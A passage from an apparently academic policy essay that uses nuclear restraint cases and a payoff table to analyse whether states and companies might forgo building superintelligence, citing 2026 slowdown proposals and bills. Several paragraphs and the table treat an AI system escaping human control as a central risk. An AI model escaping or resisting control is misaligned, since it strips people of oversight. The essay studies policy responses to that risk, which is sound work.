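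This reverses part of Solingen's argument, because the business groups she expected to oppose nuclear programmes have now invested in AI. They would have reason to want restraint only if foreign governments penalised the race, or if the businesses came to expect an accident that would ruin their investments.

Private ownership also makes a government's promise to forgo superintelligence harder to keep and to believe. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. A state that made this promise would have to stop its own companies from building superintelligence, and perhaps from moving abroad to do so. Its rivals might doubt that it had stopped them. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private developer, as an extension of American state power.

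Some opposition comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build a plan for a slowdown (Nolan 2026). In the nuclear programmes that Sagan studied, scientists more often lobbied for the weapon. But employees do not control their companies' investments, and their request for government help suggests they doubt the companies will slow down alone.

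Companies would accept a pause more easily if they had another use for their chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models. Companies would keep their customers and most of their revenue. Sweden's weapons researchers similarly had other defence work when their programme ended. AI investors would be harder to satisfy, because they have paid for expected growth as well as present sales.

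### When builders fear their own project

Before the first nuclear test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the danger below that. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments racing for superintelligence might accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control of it, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

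Many people in AI think their own work could be that dangerous. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the paper on sabotage and now leads Meta's AI work, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling AI that improves itself without constraint. Erlander thought a bomb would make Sweden less safe because of how its enemies would react, but superintelligence might endanger the state that built it even if no enemy reacted.

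Axios describes the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by continuing although all would be better off if everyone stopped. Whether states face the same dilemma depends on how large they think the danger is. Suppose that two rivals each decide whether to build, that every project has the same independent chance of escaping control, and that each state would lose 1,000 if this happened. If nothing goes wrong, a state that builds alone gains 50 and its rival loses 100. If both build, neither gains an advantage.

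| Risk from each project | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Build: +40; hold back: 0 | Build: −20; hold back: −109 | Build in either case |
| 7% | Build: −24; hold back: 0 | Build: −135; hold back: −163 | Do what the rival does |
| 15% | Build: −108; hold back: 0 | Build: −278; hold back: −235 | Hold back in either case |

With these numbers, a state should build advanced AI if the risk is below about 4.8 percent and hold back if it is above 10 percent, regardless of what its rival does. Between those levels, each state wants to hold back as long as the other does, so reliable inspections might be enough to sustain an agreement. Below the lower level, an agreement would also need penalties, because each state would gain by cheating.

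The two governments must also agree about the danger. If one puts the risk at 1 percent, it will build the system, and a rival that puts it at 7 percent will then build one too. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because armed forces want some of the dangerous abilities, such as hacking. They assume, in effect, that the military gain will outweigh the fear. But militaries can change their minds, as Sweden's did, and officers who believed the system might escape their control would have good reason to reconsider.

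### Calls to slow down and proposed bans in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if other developers agreed and someone could enforce it. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai observed that such a pause would require verification and, by implication, the participation of both the United States and China. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though he said progress would still seem fast.

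Critics replied that this would help China. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with President Trump, who had been posting about who would win the AI race. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined American legislation that would let the government block risky training and would require developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his plan would change how and when companies reach more advanced AI without committing any state to forgo it.

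Other proposals more closely resemble nuclear restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while leaving current applications available. Its members would rely on verification because they do not trust each other.

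In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban the development and operation of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support it and seek an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government declined, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was considering narrower measures on national security.

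Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their American bill. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. On the same day, technology executives urged the United Nations to act, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

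Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and no state is known to have renounced superintelligence or any other AI capability that it could build.

The bills do show some politicians trying to establish a norm. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon a country could wield. If governments came to believe this, none would have reason to seek an exemption, because no one could control the system. That would give the norm an advantage over the NPT, which Argentina and Brazil objected to for decades because it let five states keep the bomb.

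That belief is still far from universal. Robichaud points out that the taboo on nuclear weapons followed the suffering at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI promises enormous benefits and has caused no comparable disaster. Hatz finds that researchers often cite the lack of agreement about AI's risks as a limit of the nuclear comparison. In Rublee's terms, a government persuaded of the danger might hold back even if a rival did not, while one that merely conformed would probably resume development once others appeared to be gaining from it.

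### The closest nuclear cases

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because governments can learn from failed policies and past proposals widen the range of ideas they will consider. Which nuclear case is most useful depends on which state is deciding whether to forgo advanced AI.

| State deciding about AI | Closest nuclear case | What is similar | Where the comparison fails |
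|---|---|---|---|
| The United States or China, without an agreement | The superpowers in 1946 | Leading rivals with no protector and little trust | Each may now fear its own project as well as its rival's |
| The same two, with mutual inspections | Argentina and Brazil | Each could check the other without a stronger state in charge | The two neighbours posed little threat to each other, and their programmes made no profit |
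| An American ally that imports its chips | South Korea in 1975 | The United States controls something the project needs | The ally might copy or steal a finished model |
| A capable state with a public campaign, such as Britain | Sweden | Politicians can debate a ban before any treaty exists | Sweden had years to decide and gave up little commercial value |

Time may be the most serious difference between the nuclear and AI cases. Robichaud advises people not to despair if the first rules for AI are weak, because the nuclear rules took about three decades to become strong. The NPT opened for signature 23 years after the first nuclear test, and Erlander could postpone Sweden's decision for a decade. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer, so governments may not have decades. Slowing development could therefore matter, even though it is not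 restraint. Levite similarly advised outsiders to buy time with governments that were hedging.

South Africa and Ukraine are less helpful precedents because they gave up weapons that already existed. In South Africa, the IAEA could check the declared uranium against the enrichment plant's records. An inspector could watch a company delete a trained model, but no similar check of records could show that no copy remained. A promise not to build superintelligence would therefore be easier to check than a promise to destroy it.
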